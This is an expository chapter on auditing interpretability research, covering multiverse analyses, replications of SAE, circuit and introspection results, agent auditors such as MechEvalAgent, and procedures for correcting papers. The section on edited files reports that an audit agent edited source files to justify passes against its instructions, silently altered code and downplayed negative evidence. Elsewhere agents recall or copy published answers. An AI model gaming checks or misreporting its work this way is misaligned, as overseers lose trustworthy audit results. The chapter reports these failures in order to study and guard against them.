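Few auditors can run thousands of specifications. Even five choices with three options each give 243 combinations. Changing one choice at a time takes only 11 runs, including the original, and trying every combination of the two most influential choices adds four more. This approach can miss other choices that matter only together. In Mahale's grid, the type of ablation alone explained 4.4% of the variation in circuit size, but the particular combination of ablation and corrupted prompts explained 78.8%. An auditor should vary closely linked choices like these together from the start.

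She should write down the claim, the variations and what would count as a different result before running anything. Otherwise she can get almost any verdict by adding variations that agree with the original result or variations that contradict it. She also needs to exclude variations that answer a different question. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had 150 AI agents analyse the same stock-market data. Those that measured trading volume in dollars found that it rose by about 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found a fall of 4.6%, and both can be correct because they answer different questions.

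Gao and Xiao then used AI agents to run multiverse analyses of ten studies from a management journal. One agent listed alternative choices, and another rejected 281 of the 1,857 options as invalid before anyone had seen a result. Further agents wrote and checked the code for 1,755 specifications, for $28 to $96 per study. In one study, all 216 specifications gave an effect in the published direction, though typically about half as large. In another, only 22% gave an effect in the published direction, and none of those effects was statistically significant. The published papers often did not discuss the choices that mattered most.

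The results also depended on which alternatives the model proposed. Repeating the whole procedure with a second company's model gave the same overall verdict on six of the ten studies. For one of the others, the published conclusion held in 10% of the first model's specifications and 46% of the second's, because the second model's alternatives never included an important control. An auditor should therefore collect alternatives from several people or models, and from papers that reached a different conclusion.

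For a feature screening, a reasonable set of variations might include another way of averaging over tokens, a second SAE of similar quality, a fresh set of prompts and a different ranking method. The analyst should count runs that retrain the SAE with a new seed separately, since seed noise is not a choice she makes. If the variations select different numbers of latents or edges, she should compare selections of equal size as well as the full selections. Her report should list every run, including those that crashed or found nothing.

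The share of specifications that agree is not the probability that the claim is true. In one of Gao and Xiao's ten studies, 91 of 192 specifications supported the published conclusion, but 90 of those 91 also found an "effect" before the supposed cause had occurred. The share also depends on which options are included. *CIRCUS* (2026), which scores each edge of a circuit by how often it appears across a chosen set of settings, notes this about its own method. If an auditor tries four nearly identical ways of averaging over tokens and one that takes the highest activation, averaging will get four times the weight, so she should count the four as one option.

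## Replicating a finding with new code, models or data

Varying the choices in an analysis of one model can't show whether the claim holds in any other model. That requires replicating the work in another model, ideally in a way that lets researchers tell why a result differs.

### Designing a replication

The auditor first has to decide what kind of claim she is testing, because that determines what would count against it. The claim that some latents respond to mentions of coffee in several languages needs only one good example. The claim that automated labels are reliable needs a failure rate from a random sample of latents. The claim that every large chat model has some property is false if one suitable model lacks it.

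A researcher replicating a finding should keep the prompts, the measure and the threshold for success fixed, and change only what she wants to test. Some settings can't stay the same when the model changes. Layer 20 of a 32-layer model has no exact counterpart in an 80-layer model, and a suitable steering strength depends on the scale of the activations. She has to choose such settings again for the new model, using prompts that aren't in the final test.

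If the effect does not recur, the most useful next step is to run the new code on the original model:

| New code, original model | New code, new model | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | Effect | The claim holds in both models, unless both analyses share a flaw |
| Effect | No effect | The claim is true but does not carry over, or the settings do not suit the new model |
| No effect | Effect | The settings do not suit the original model |
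| No effect | No effect | The original result is wrong, or the new code is |

A positive control, an effect that the new code should certainly detect, helps decide between the two explanations in the last row. With closed models such as Claude, outsiders can't run the new code on the original model.

Soon after Bricken and colleagues published their work in 2023, *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper* described a replication using an SAE for a different one-layer model. The main result recurred, since six of the first eight ordinary latents seemed interpretable (a 95% interval of 35 to 97%). But about 60% of all latents were active on fewer than one token in 10,000, compared with 7% in Anthropic's SAE, and this difference has many possible causes.

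The difference could have come from the model, from a simpler method of reviving inactive latents, or from a bug the author disclosed, which let the decoder directions drift from their intended length of 1. A later run on a two-layer model produced few of these very rare latents, but it also trained the SAE on a different set of activations, so it did not isolate the cause. The main result became more credible because it held despite these changes, but the 60% figure is weak evidence about Anthropic's SAE.

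### Coffee and coffins

In 2024, Anthropic reported in *Scaling Monosemanticity* that it had used SAEs with up to 34 million latents to find interpretable features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and that these features could be used to steer the model. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt tested both claims on Llama 3.1 8B in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026). They used published SAEs for all 32 layers, with about 32,000 latents each and labels written by OpenAI's o4-mini.

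The team reproduced the basic results. A latent in layer 18 labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms" was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese. It was also more active on sentences closer to the topic. When the team amplified it, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita.

They picked this latent because it had a clear meaning and a normal activation pattern, and other latents did worse. One in layer 29, labelled "references to coffee", responded to the letters "coff", and suppressing it made the model write "casket" instead of "coffin" in a sentence about a funeral. A latent in layer 18 was supposedly about exposure to hazards or influential experiences, but it also responded to a photographer's exposure settings. Another, labelled as climate change, was active on almost 97% of tokens. Amplifying a tennis latent changed the sport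 the model named as its favourite from baseball to soccer, and the model named tennis only at twice that strength.

Ronge and colleagues also tested whether labels can distinguish five coffee latents in layer 18. They chose ten terms to fit each label and expected each latent to be the most active on its own terms. They conclude that the labels fail this test. In their table, the right latent was the most active for two of the five groups of terms. Guessing would get one right on average, so five latents are too few to show much either way.

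The cause of the failures is unclear. Anthropic studied only the middle layer of its model, so its claim does not cover the "coff" latent in layer 29, but it does cover the exposure latent. Anthropic's largest SAE also had about a thousand times as many latents, and a larger dictionary might have had separate latents for hazards and photography. Or the exposure latent's label may be wrong, since "the word exposure" would fit the examples. Ronge and colleagues acknowledge that the problem could lie in the latent, its label or the steering.

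The steering methods differ too. Anthropic sets a latent to a fixed value, such as five times its highest observed activation. Ronge and colleagues describe adding a multiple $c$ of the latent's current value $z$:

$$z' = z + cz = (1+c)\,z$$

If the code follows this formula, a latent that is inactive on a token stays at zero whatever the value of $c$. In that case, the two teams' steering strengths are not comparable, and the formula may cause some of the weak or odd effects.

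Ronge and colleagues argue that even a few easily found failures are worrying in safety-critical uses. That is fair, but their examples can't show how common such failures are. If an auditor drew 100 latents at random and found 30 bad labels, she could estimate the failure rate at about 22 to 40%. Repeating the audit with a larger SAE on the same model would show how much the dictionary's size affects the failure rate.

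### When the new test is easier

A replication can also get better results than the original because its test is easier. In *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks*, Formica, Gregis and colleagues (2025) studied a method from software engineering that fits a decision tree to neuron activations and extracts rules from it. A rule might be that an image contains a certain feature if one neuron's activation is below 0.68 and another's is below 0.34. The rule's precision is the share of images satisfying it that have the feature, and its recall is the share of images with the feature that satisfy it.

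Formica and colleagues could not reproduce the original results because the code was not public, one dataset belonged to Boeing, and the original team had not shared the training settings or its retrained network for the other dataset. They therefore wrote new code and used two other datasets, one of handwritten digits and one of microscope images of lymphomas.

| Study | Images | Average precision | Average recall |
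|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Airport runways | 76.7% | 61.9% |
| Original | Road scenes | 74.3% | 32.1% |
| Replication | Handwritten digits | 99.6% | 60.3% |
| Replication | Lymphomas | 99.4% | 46.1% |

The precision looks much better, but the features are of a different kind. The original features included shadows on a runway and whether a pedestrian was moving. In the replication, every feature was a class the network had learned to output, or a combination of such classes. For six of the ten digits, the rule starts with a condition on the last-layer neuron for that digit, which appears to be the network's score for it.

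The lymphoma test is close to circular. The dataset had no labels for small image patches, so the team kept the patches that a published network classified with a score above 95% and used its predictions as labels. They then looked for rules in what appears to be the same network.

The original average for runways is also misleading, because two of the 12 features had precisions of 0% and 13.5%, while the other ten averaged 90.6%. The replication shows that someone else can implement the method and get accurate rules for a network's output classes. It gives much less support for using the method on features that the network was not trained to output.

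### A new method on a known mechanism

*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, kept the model and task of a 2023 study by Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien but changed the method. In the task, GPT-2 small reads "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" and should continue with a later year. The 2023 study found MLP neurons that together suppress earlier years and promote later ones. Goodfire looked for this mechanism with a cross-layer transcoder, whose latents predict the MLP outputs of their own layer and all later ones. Because the model is the same, any mismatch with the earlier result must come from the method.

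Many of the influential latents did promote larger numbers. But one of the strongest promoted years above 60 almost regardless of the year in the prompt, and another had an effect only when that year was 1711. Some, such as a latent that promoted even numbers, had no obvious connection to the task.

Part of this follows from how Goodfire measured a latent's effect. For input year $y$ and output year $t$, the contribution of latent $f$ is

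$$A_f(y,t) = a_f(y)\,\Big\langle \sum_i d_f^{(i)},\; u_t \Big\rangle$$

where $a_f(y)$ is the latent's activation, $d_f^{(i)}$ is the direction it writes to layer $i$, and $u_t$ is the direction that raises the score of $t$. Only $a_f$ depends on the input year, and it is never negative. A latent therefore promotes the same years whenever it is active, and its cut-off can't move from 11 to 50 when the prompt does. Several latents with different cut-offs have to produce the "greater than" behaviour together. To test this, one could add up their contributions and check whether the combined cut-off follows the input year. Single neurons face almost the same restriction, so the formula doesn't explain why they looked tidier in the earlier study.

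Another likely reason is that Goodfire selected its latents using only the prompt about 1711, while the 2023 study combined results from many prompts. Goodfire was therefore likely to miss latents that matter for other years, which it lists as a limitation. Repeating the selection with all the years would show whether the transcoder or the choice of prompt caused the difference.

### Zero out of 400

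Anthropic researcher Jack Lindsey tested whether Claude can notice changes to its own activations. He added a concept's direction to the activations and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. An answer passed if it was coherent and immediately reported an injected thought and named the concept. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 passed about 20% of the time at the best layer and injection strength.

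*Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports no passes in 400 trials, with 20 trials for each combination of two concepts, five strengths and two prompt versions. If all the trials were comparable to Lindsey's best setting, the pass rate there would be below 0.75% with 95% confidence. But Lindsey's 20% pass rate applies only to the best strength, and the replication ran only 80 trials at each strength.

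Two concepts is also a very small sample. If a model always passed with a fifth of concepts and never with the rest, two concepts chosen at random would both fail 64% of the time, however often the researcher repeated the trials. Testing more concepts would therefore have been more informative than running more repeats. Both concepts had worked in Claude, but they may be difficult for Llama.

At high strengths, Llama named the injected concept, although its text turned into nonsense, so the injections did reach the model. This positive control rules out code that does nothing, but not the other explanations the author lists, such as the compression of Llama's weights to eight bits or small differences in the injection code. The author tentatively concludes that the ability comes from Anthropic's training, but the result also fits these alternatives. Running a smaller Llama model at full precision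 and at eight bits would test the effect of compression with little compute.

Other replications did find an effect in open models but questioned its meaning. *Introspection or confusion?* reports that the effect was easy to reproduce in small models but came from the noise that steering adds. That noise might make a model answer "yes" more often, which a researcher can check with unrelated questions whose right answer is "no". *Introspection or entropy?* accepts that some models sometimes notice injected concepts but argues that this is not enough to count as introspection. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) found that the models' reports were narrow and depended on the prompt. A model may notice a disturbance without being able to name the concept, so these results are compatible with zero passes on a test that required doing both.

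### When the effect recurs but the explanation changes

*Internal state control is a general property of LLMs* replicated another of Lindsey's experiments. He had asked Claude to write out a sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word. The word's direction was more present in the activations when he told the model to think about it. The replication found the same difference in all 14 open models tested, which had 0.3 billion to 235 billion parameters.

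A few activation dimensions in the Gemma models are so large that they dominate any comparison of directions, and the results were very noisy until the team subtracted the average activation. Without this step, the team might have reported that the effect was unreliable in Gemma. The adjustment was fair because the team calculated the average from prompts that mentioned none of the concepts, so subtracting it could not create the effect.

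Lindsey had seen a larger difference in earlier, less capable Claude models, but the open models showed no clear trend with size. To compare the open models, the team used the layer where each word's difference was largest. They searched 19 relative depths in every model so that deeper models would not have more chances of a large maximum. With only a few models per family, they could not rule out a trend.

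The team suspects the instruction merely marks the coming sentence as worth attending to, a mechanism Lindsey had also proposed. If a model with 0.3 billion parameters shows the effect, the effect probably doesn't require sophisticated self-monitoring. The largest models may still produce it differently, and the team says confirming the mechanism would require analyzing the attention circuits.

*Reproducibility Study of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Wiegman, Perotti and colleagues, 2025) re-examined what GPT-2, the model used in the original study, does when a prompt contradicts a fact it has learned, for example by saying that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. In the original study, Ortu and colleagues had concluded that recalling the fact and copying the false statement compete mainly in later layers, and that a few specialised attention heads drive this competition. Wiegman and colleagues confirmed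 both claims.

The original study tracked logits, the raw scores that a model gives to possible next tokens. If every logit rises by 2, no token becomes more likely, so the replication also tracked the normalised scores. The main claims held with this measure as well.

But Wiegman and colleagues came to see the "factual recall" heads as regulators of copying, which reduce copying of false information and increase copying of true information. Researchers could compare the two accounts by using a prompt with nothing to copy. The heads should still help the model there if they recall facts, but not if they only regulate copying.

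### Who replicates this work

Most researchers have little reason to do replications, which take a lot of time, often aren't novel enough for a full publication, and may end in a mismatch nobody can explain. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which began in 2018, tries to make the work more rewarding. Participants test the claims of published papers and submit their reports to *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), the journal that published Wiegman and colleagues' study. TMLR judges papers on whether the evidence supports the claims and does not require a new method.

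The study of internal state control came from a fellowship that Second Look Research ran in the summer of 2026 to replicate AI safety research. The other finished replications it lists as examples are about what models write, such as whether their written reasoning mentions a hint they used. So the fellowship has so far added little evidence about SAEs or circuits.

The fellows found that some code was incomplete and some settings differed from those in the papers, and writing up a result sometimes took longer than the programming. Once a replication works, repeating it on a new model is much cheaper. The organisers estimate that this would cost up to about $5,000 per paper, and they plan to have a part-time undergraduate rerun selected experiments when new models come out, with a more experienced researcher reading the results before publication. However, newer models may have been trained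 on the original papers, so a model's answers about injected thoughts may be influenced by information about the experiment's purpose.

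## Using AI agents as auditors

Replication takes a lot of work and earns little credit, so several groups have tried giving part of it to AI agents, which are language models that can open files, write code and run it. Agents can re-run released code, as in ReproBridge, and carry out multiverse analyses, as in Gao and Xiao's study. To audit a whole paper, an agent also has to judge whether the conclusions follow from the results.

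### How MechEvalAgent audits a project

In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) describe MechEvalAgent, a system they built on Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code to audit interpretability research. For each project, the system receives a plan stating the goal and method, along with the code, the data, a code walkthrough and the final report. Human researchers rarely publish a plan, so for their projects the team extracted the goals, claims and methods from the paper.

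Separate agents carry out the steps of the audit:

1. One agent compares the plan, the code, the recorded results and the conclusions. It also checks whether the main results come with error bars or a significance test.
2. Another runs the code block by block and checks that each block works and computes what it should.
3. A third repeats the experiment in a new session, using the plan, the code and the walkthrough but not the report.
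4. A verifying agent compares this replication with the original report. The numbers have to agree within 5%, and the conclusions have to match. It also looks for signs that the replicating agent used outside information.
5. The last agent tests whether the finding holds for a new model or new inputs. It has up to three attempts to find suitable ones.

Each agent marks the items on its part of a checklist as passed or failed and gives a short reason for each verdict.

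The replicating agent doesn't see the report, because it might copy the published numbers. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) cites a benchmark in which agents with access to the paper sometimes copied its numbers when missing files made reproduction impossible.

### What the agent and the humans found

Bai and colleagues tested MechEvalAgent on 30 interpretability projects. In ten, a research agent had tried to replicate a known result, such as the IOI circuit. In another ten, it had explored an open question, such as how a model recognises sarcasm. The last ten were code repositories from human researchers' published work.

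Three of the paper's authors audited the same projects with the same checklist, one person per project. They averaged 2.2 hours per project overall and 3.35 hours per human-written repository. MechEvalAgent usually took less than 30 minutes for the agent-made projects and about an hour for the human-written ones.

Human reviewers found 87 failures, and MechEvalAgent found 67 of them. It also reported 51 that the humans had missed. One of those was in a project about how a model predicts acronyms, where the research agent had reported a logit correlation of 0.66 as a measure of its circuit's quality. The original code had used only the first 20 examples, which the report didn't mention. MechEvalAgent used the full dataset and got 0.72, so the shortcut hadn't inflated the result.

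In the IOI project, the research agent concluded that its evidence "strongly supports" the proposed circuit. But in its own test, the circuit retained −4.2% of the full model's performance, which means that the circuit alone scored the wrong name slightly higher than the correct one. The human judge also noticed a problem, but wrote only that the justification was insufficient. In a project on unanswerable questions, MechEvalAgent pointed out that removing the circuit did only 0.73 times as much damage as removing random components.

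A human judge criticised one project for switching to GPT-2 Medium without a reason. Reading the code helped the agent avoid this mistake, because the code switched models only after another model had failed to load. In another project, only the human noticed that a neuron's reported support of +0.13 came from a single translation task, not the average over all tasks.

The ten human-written repositories included ROME, whose code uses two different keys where the paper uses one. This known error would have been a good test of MechEvalAgent, but Bai and colleagues don't report whether the agent detected it.

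### What 80% agreement means

The agent and the humans gave the same verdict on more than 80% of checklist items. Agreement fell to about 45% when Bai and colleagues withheld the code from the agent, or let the agent read the code but not run it.

Both figures are hard to interpret because most items pass. Around 20 items apply to each project, which makes about 600 verdicts. If the humans failed 87 of these, an auditor who passed every item would have agreed with them about 85% of the time. The agent found 67 of the 87 failures that the humans identified, and this share (77%) is therefore more informative.

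The restricted versions did worse than they would have by passing every item, so they must have failed many items that the humans passed. Bai and colleagues confirm that these versions failed items too readily. For example, the restricted versions had to judge whether results were stable across runs, which they couldn't test. The drop to 45% shows that an agent needs to run code to answer questions about running it, but reading code can still be useful. In *ReproRepo* (2026), for a large share of papers, agents that only read the code found at least one problem that people had reported on GitHub, though the agents often couldn't identify the exact cause.

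The count of 51 extra failures is also uncertain. An appendix gives the average number of issues per project that only the agent found, and these averages add up to about 137 over the 30 projects. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The human judges rated the agent's explanations above 4.7 out of 5, but they had also helped write the paper, and they rated only one of the agent's three runs.

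### Why over 90% of projects failed on reproducibility

Over 90% of the 30 projects had at least one reproducibility failure. A research agent had produced 20 of the projects, so this figure is not an error rate for published papers.

The counting rule also makes failures very likely. The team ran each audit three times and counted an item as failed if it failed in any run, and one failed item was enough for a project to count. About ten items concern reproducibility, so a project had to receive about 30 passes in a row. Even if every item deserved to pass and the agent wrongly failed only 3% of them, independently each time, the chance of at least one failure would be

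$$1 - 0.97^{30} \approx 0.60$$

Some items have little to do with whether the results are correct. A project fails one item if it repeats a block of code, and the agent and the humans agreed on this item only 30 to 40% of the time. A project fails another if a block produces an error, although research agents often fixed such errors in a later block. When the team counted an item as failed only if it failed in at least two of the three runs, agreement with the humans rose to 89.4%.

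Since only one person judged each project, the study can't show how often two humans would have agreed. Outside experts might also have read the checklist differently from the people who wrote it.

### Edited files and lenient verdicts

In early runs, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited a project's source files to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this. The team then restricted its access to the files and used version control to detect changes. Stricter instructions nearly eliminated the problem. The agent also sometimes ran only selected functions instead of rerunning the exact code, or changed its copy of the code without saying so.

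Anyone using such an agent should give it a read-only copy of the project and compare file hashes before and after the audit. Keeping the code that the agent ran is also useful, since the agent can still make and run an altered copy.

When the checklist was ambiguous, the agent tended to give a pass, and it sometimes played down negative evidence. Counting one failure in three runs as an overall failure partly compensates for this leniency but produces more false alarms. Bai and colleagues suggest using disagreement between runs to choose cases for a human to inspect.

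### Remembering a result instead of deriving it

An agent may repeat a paper's findings from its training data even if it isn't given the paper. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 to work out what each component of a known circuit does. They tested it on six circuits from published studies and had GPT-5 compare its explanations with the published ones. The agent did fairly well. But when they asked Claude about the IOI circuit without providing any experimental results, it listed specific attention heads by layer and number and described their roles.

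It would have been easy to miss that Claude recognised the task, because it didn't say so while analysing the circuit, mostly avoided the original paper's terms, and still got some components wrong. For some of the other circuits, it could guess plausible roles for the components from the task alone.

To find out whether the agent used its experiments at all, the team mixed noise into the results it received:

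$$\text{result shown} = (1-\alpha)\cdot\text{real result} + \alpha\cdot\text{shuffled result}$$

At $\alpha = 1$, the agent sees only shuffled results, so any success must come from memory or guessing. Its accuracy fell substantially once $\alpha$ exceeded 0.7, so memory alone can't explain its performance. Below that level, accuracy hardly changed, perhaps because the agent filled gaps from memory or could still detect the real pattern despite the noise.

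The replication tasks for MechEvalAgent included three of the same behaviours: IOI, acronyms and comparing years. Bai and colleagues suspect that memory could explain why the research agent claimed strong support for a circuit that performed at −4.2%. To reduce this risk, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues tested models on papers that appeared after the models' training data ended (*Auditing AI peer reviewers*, 2026). An auditor who has to use an older paper can first ask the model what it remembers, then change the experiment so that the published answer would be wrong.

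The published answer may also be wrong. Earlier researchers had described one attention head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token. Haklay and colleagues checked this on 150 texts and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. An agent that accurately reported the head's behavior could lose marks for disagreeing with the earlier description.

Comparing only final answers also does not show how the agent reached them. A single call to Claude with a fixed set of results scored about as well as the agent that designed its own experiments. The extra experiments may not have helped, or the scoring may have failed to detect the benefit.

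As a partial alternative, Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly affect the model's predictions. They exchange the weights that determine which tokens a head attends to, and separately those that determine what it writes. The distance between heads $h_1$ and $h_2$ is the average effect of the two exchanges:

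$$\mathrm{dist}(h_1,h_2) = \tfrac12\big(D_{\text{attend}} + D_{\text{write}}\big)$$

Each $D$ measures how much the exchange changes the model's next-token probabilities. A good grouping of heads has short distances within groups and long distances between groups. On a scale from −1 to 1, the groupings in the published studies scored between 0.02 and 0.21, and random groupings between −0.28 and −0.18. The agent's average scores were mostly close to zero. The test can show that two heads are interchangeable, but not whether the agent has described their function correctly.

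### Finding errors in published papers

A cheaper approach is to give a language model only the paper and ask it to find mistakes. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon et al., 2025) did this with GPT-5 for 2,500 papers from NeurIPS, ICLR and TMLR, at less than $0.50 per paper. One call looked for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas or inconsistent numbers, and a second call tried to remove false alarms. The system flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper.

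The researchers checked all 316 flags in 60 of the papers and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. They considered 86 of the confirmed mistakes substantive. In one paper, an invalid step in a proof undermined three of the four main theoretical results. Many mistakes were smaller, such as the number of optimisation steps being 500 in the text but 1,000 in a table. False alarms typically came from unusual notation or from errors in converting the PDF to text, such as a lost square root.

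The 60 papers all had at least one flag that the system rated potentially substantive, so its precision may be different for other papers. The system also missed 40% of the 90 errors that the researchers planted in papers they had co-written.

Other models and prompts can produce far more false alarms. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026), three models reported "clear errors" in most of the published articles they were given. In a manual check of 30 articles, some of the reported errors were wrong and others were correct but trivial. Only two plausibly pointed to a real problem, and these were too complex to settle.

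Error detection has improved quickly. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) collected 91 errors from 83 papers, all acknowledged by the papers' authors. The best model at the time, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of them, and only 6.1% of its flags matched a known error. A year later, *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) used 29 mathematical errors from this collection. A single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of them, and a system that divides the paper among several agents found 89.7%. The grading was more lenient than in the original study, so the scores aren't directly comparable.

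Jayaram and colleagues measured only how many of these errors the tool detected, so the test gives no estimate of precision. They also offered the tool to authors before two conferences. Of the 733 who answered a survey for the machine-learning conference ICML, 64.8% found the feedback mostly or entirely grounded in fact. The tool sometimes flagged a correct proof as wrong.

Zubeldia and colleagues planted 180 errors in 15 machine-learning preprints, and the best system found 81.1% of them. Most systems had false-positive rates below 10%, but language models made most of the judgements behind these rates, and the team compared them with a human's on only one paper. In a parallel test on astrophysics papers, letting Claude run code and look up papers raised its detection of numerical errors from 79.1% to 91.1%.

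Omissions are harder for AI agents to notice than other errors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some of them by deleting text. The best system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven that they all missed were deletions, such as the removal of a statement that the researchers had reported every measure. A feature analysis would have a similar omission if the team didn't report every layer it screened.

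A model that reads only the paper also can't find an error that exists only in the code, such as the one in ROME.

### Dividing the work between code, agents and people

Ordinary code should do every check it can settle. Zhaohe Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, tested a script that traces each number in a report to its source file. The script flagged all 49 reports that disagreed with their results files or logs, but none of 25 fabricated results that were wrong in the same way in the report, the results file and the log. A language model flagged 23 of those 25, so it's worth using a model as well.

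Agents suit work that needs some interpretation but leaves evidence others can check, such as installing old software, matching equations to code, or running a null control. But the errors they report need checking, especially when real errors are rare. In one of Dong's tests on scientific code, a language model that read each program once flagged 61.7% of defective programs and 19.8% of correct ones. If 10 of 100 programs were defective, it would flag about 6 of those and 18 of the other 90, so three quarters of its flags would be false alarms.

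Using several different models finds more errors, because they tend to miss different ones. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), only about 32% of the errors found by at least one of three models were caught by all three. Each additional model also adds false alarms, so an agent should support every flag with a short script or calculation that a person can run in a few minutes.

People still have to decide what a failed check means. *RECLAIM* (2026) tested whether agents could reproduce machine-learning papers. The strongest agent reproduced 41% of papers when the code, data and trained weights were available, 27% without the weights and 12% without the code. An agent's failure to replicate a finding is therefore weak evidence against it.

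Dong, Zhang and Zheng organised such an audit for the conference STAI-X 2026. Authors first stated which results their code should reproduce and what might prevent this, such as private data or long running times. An agent then checked 133 tables and figures from 36 papers, and human reviewers approved every request before it went to the authors. Of the 85 unsuccessful checks, 68 needed no action from the authors, often because of limits they had already declared. Three of the 48 successful checks needed action. The reviewers raised 20 issues in total and closed all of them after the authors responded, although some results remained only partly reproduced.

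An auditor can make mistakes too. The organisers of another project, on papers from ICML 2026, claimed that a published result was wrong but later withdrew the claim because the reproduction had compared running times in different units. Before such a claim is sent to the authors, a person should reproduce the discrepancy without the agent and check the units, the settings and the passage in the paper that the claim contradicts.

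## Reporting an error and revising a published result

An auditor who suspects an error in a published result has to show that it is real, work out which conclusions it changes, and get the correction to the people who rely on the result. Suppose researchers screen an SAE's latents for sarcasm and report in a paper that latent 4,812 responds to it most strongly. They say they trained the SAE on the output of layer 12, but the auditor suspects that their screening script feeds the SAE the output of layer 11.

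### Confirming the error and measuring its effect

She starts with a minimal example, the smallest input and shortest script that show the error. Here a single sentence is enough input. She saves the model's output at both layers and compares each with the numbers that reach the SAE. If those numbers match layer 11 exactly, she doesn't need a statistical argument, and the authors can check the result in a minute.

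She also has to check which layer the SAE was trained on. If the authors collected its training data with the same faulty function, the SAE was also trained on layer 11, so the two mistakes cancel and only the layer number in the paper is wrong. She can test this by comparing how well the SAE reconstructs each layer, since it should do better on the one it was trained on.

If the error is real, she runs the original code again, corrects the one faulty line, and runs it once more:

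| Claim in the invented paper | Published | Original code, re-run | One line corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of latents that respond to sarcasm | 62 | 61 | 40 |
| AUC of the best latent | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Rank of latent 4,812 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Answers that turn sarcastic when steering with latent 4,812 | 48% | 47% | 47% |

The effect of the error is the difference between the last two columns, because both runs use the same software. The drop from 62 to 61 has some other cause, such as a newer library. If the script samples texts at random, she needs to run several seeds for each column. She also shouldn't improve anything else in the same run. If she replaced a doubtful averaging method, the authors could fairly answer that the new numbers reflect her preferences.

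In this case, the first two results are weaker than published and the third is false. The steering result still holds because the steering script has its own, correct layer setting. If she only told the authors that their code uses the wrong layer, they would have to work this out themselves.

### Writing to the authors

It makes sense to write to the authors before publishing anything. They may know of a setting that explains the discrepancy, and a formal correction often needs their cooperation. ACM, a large publisher of computing research, accepts correction requests only from the authors. On the preprint server arXiv, authors replace or withdraw a paper through their own accounts.

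A useful message contains the minimal example, the exact version of the code, the table of old and new numbers, and a list of what the auditor has not checked. It also helps to give a date by which she hopes for a reply, so that silence doesn't delay the correction indefinitely.

A public exchange about Gated SAEs is a good example of reporting and acknowledging an error. Gated SAEs are a variant that computes separately whether a latent is active and how strongly. The paper on them measures how much an SAE shrinks its reconstructions, using a factor $\gamma$ that equals 1 when there is no shrinkage. A reader called Sam questioned the formula for $\gamma$ in a forum comment. One of the authors agreed, explaining that the definition had been rearranged incorrectly to get the formula, and that a wrong substitution had also caused an error in a second equation.

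Such a rearrangement can look harmless. Suppose an activation is $x = (1, 0)$ and its reconstruction is $\hat x = (0.8, 0.2)$. One could look for the $\gamma$ that minimises $\|\hat x/\gamma - x\|^2$ or the one that minimises $\|\hat x - \gamma x\|^2$. The solutions are

$$\frac{\|\hat x\|^2}{\hat x\cdot x} = \frac{0.68}{0.8} = 0.85 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\hat x\cdot x}{\|x\|^2} = 0.8$$

These expressions are illustrative and may not be the ones in the paper. Both equal 1 when the reconstruction is perfect, so the mistake doesn't show. The author suggested that the team had missed the second mistake for a similar reason, since it makes little difference when $\gamma$ is close to 1. Testing such formulas on a nearly perfect reconstruction would reveal almost nothing, so an auditor should also test them on poor reconstructions.

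The author promised to correct both equations, update the graphs and submit a revised version. The revision matters because most readers of the paper will never see the forum. Anyone who wants to know whether the author kept this promise has to compare the versions of the paper.

If the authors don't reply or don't agree, the auditor can publish the criticism herself. As *Submission Version Availability* explains, arXiv gives a "Comment" on a paper its own identifier and does the same for the authors' reply. Any further discussion must be posted as new versions of those two documents.

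### What the venues allow

A correction is a notice that fixes an error in a published result. In a withdrawal, authors take back their paper, and in a retraction, a publisher declares a paper unreliable. But in *WithdrarXiv*, Rao, Young and colleagues (2024) collected over 14,000 papers withdrawn from arXiv and treated them all as retractions, although some may have been withdrawn for reasons other than an error.

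Each replacement of a public arXiv paper creates a new version with its own date, and the earlier versions stay available. According to *To replace an article*, authors should state what changed in the Comments field, because otherwise readers "will generally assume the worst". One of the suggested comments is "Revised argument in section 3, results unchanged". After the fifth version, replacements no longer appear in arXiv's daily emails, so a late correction may reach fewer people.

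A withdrawal also creates a new version, which gives the reason and has no full text to download. *Withdrawing an article* requires a specific reason, and a plan to update the paper doesn't count. Earlier versions remain available in full, with a banner on the web page announcing the withdrawal, but someone reading a saved PDF won't see the banner. bioRxiv's *Preprint withdrawals* (2023) describes a more visible method for biology preprints. bioRxiv adds a "Withdrawn" watermark to the PDFs of all earlier versions, and since August 2023 it has also put "Withdrawn:" at the start of the title.

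The ACL Anthology, the archive of the Association for Computational Linguistics, has the most detailed rules for conference papers. Its guide *Requesting Corrections* (2025) distinguishes an erratum, a short note to read alongside the original, from a revision, a corrected paper to read in its place. Authors submit either by opening an issue on GitHub, and for a revision they add a brief, neutral summary of the changes. The staff aim to process requests within four weeks but don't guarantee it. The original PDF stays online, and the paper's page links to the erratum or revision.

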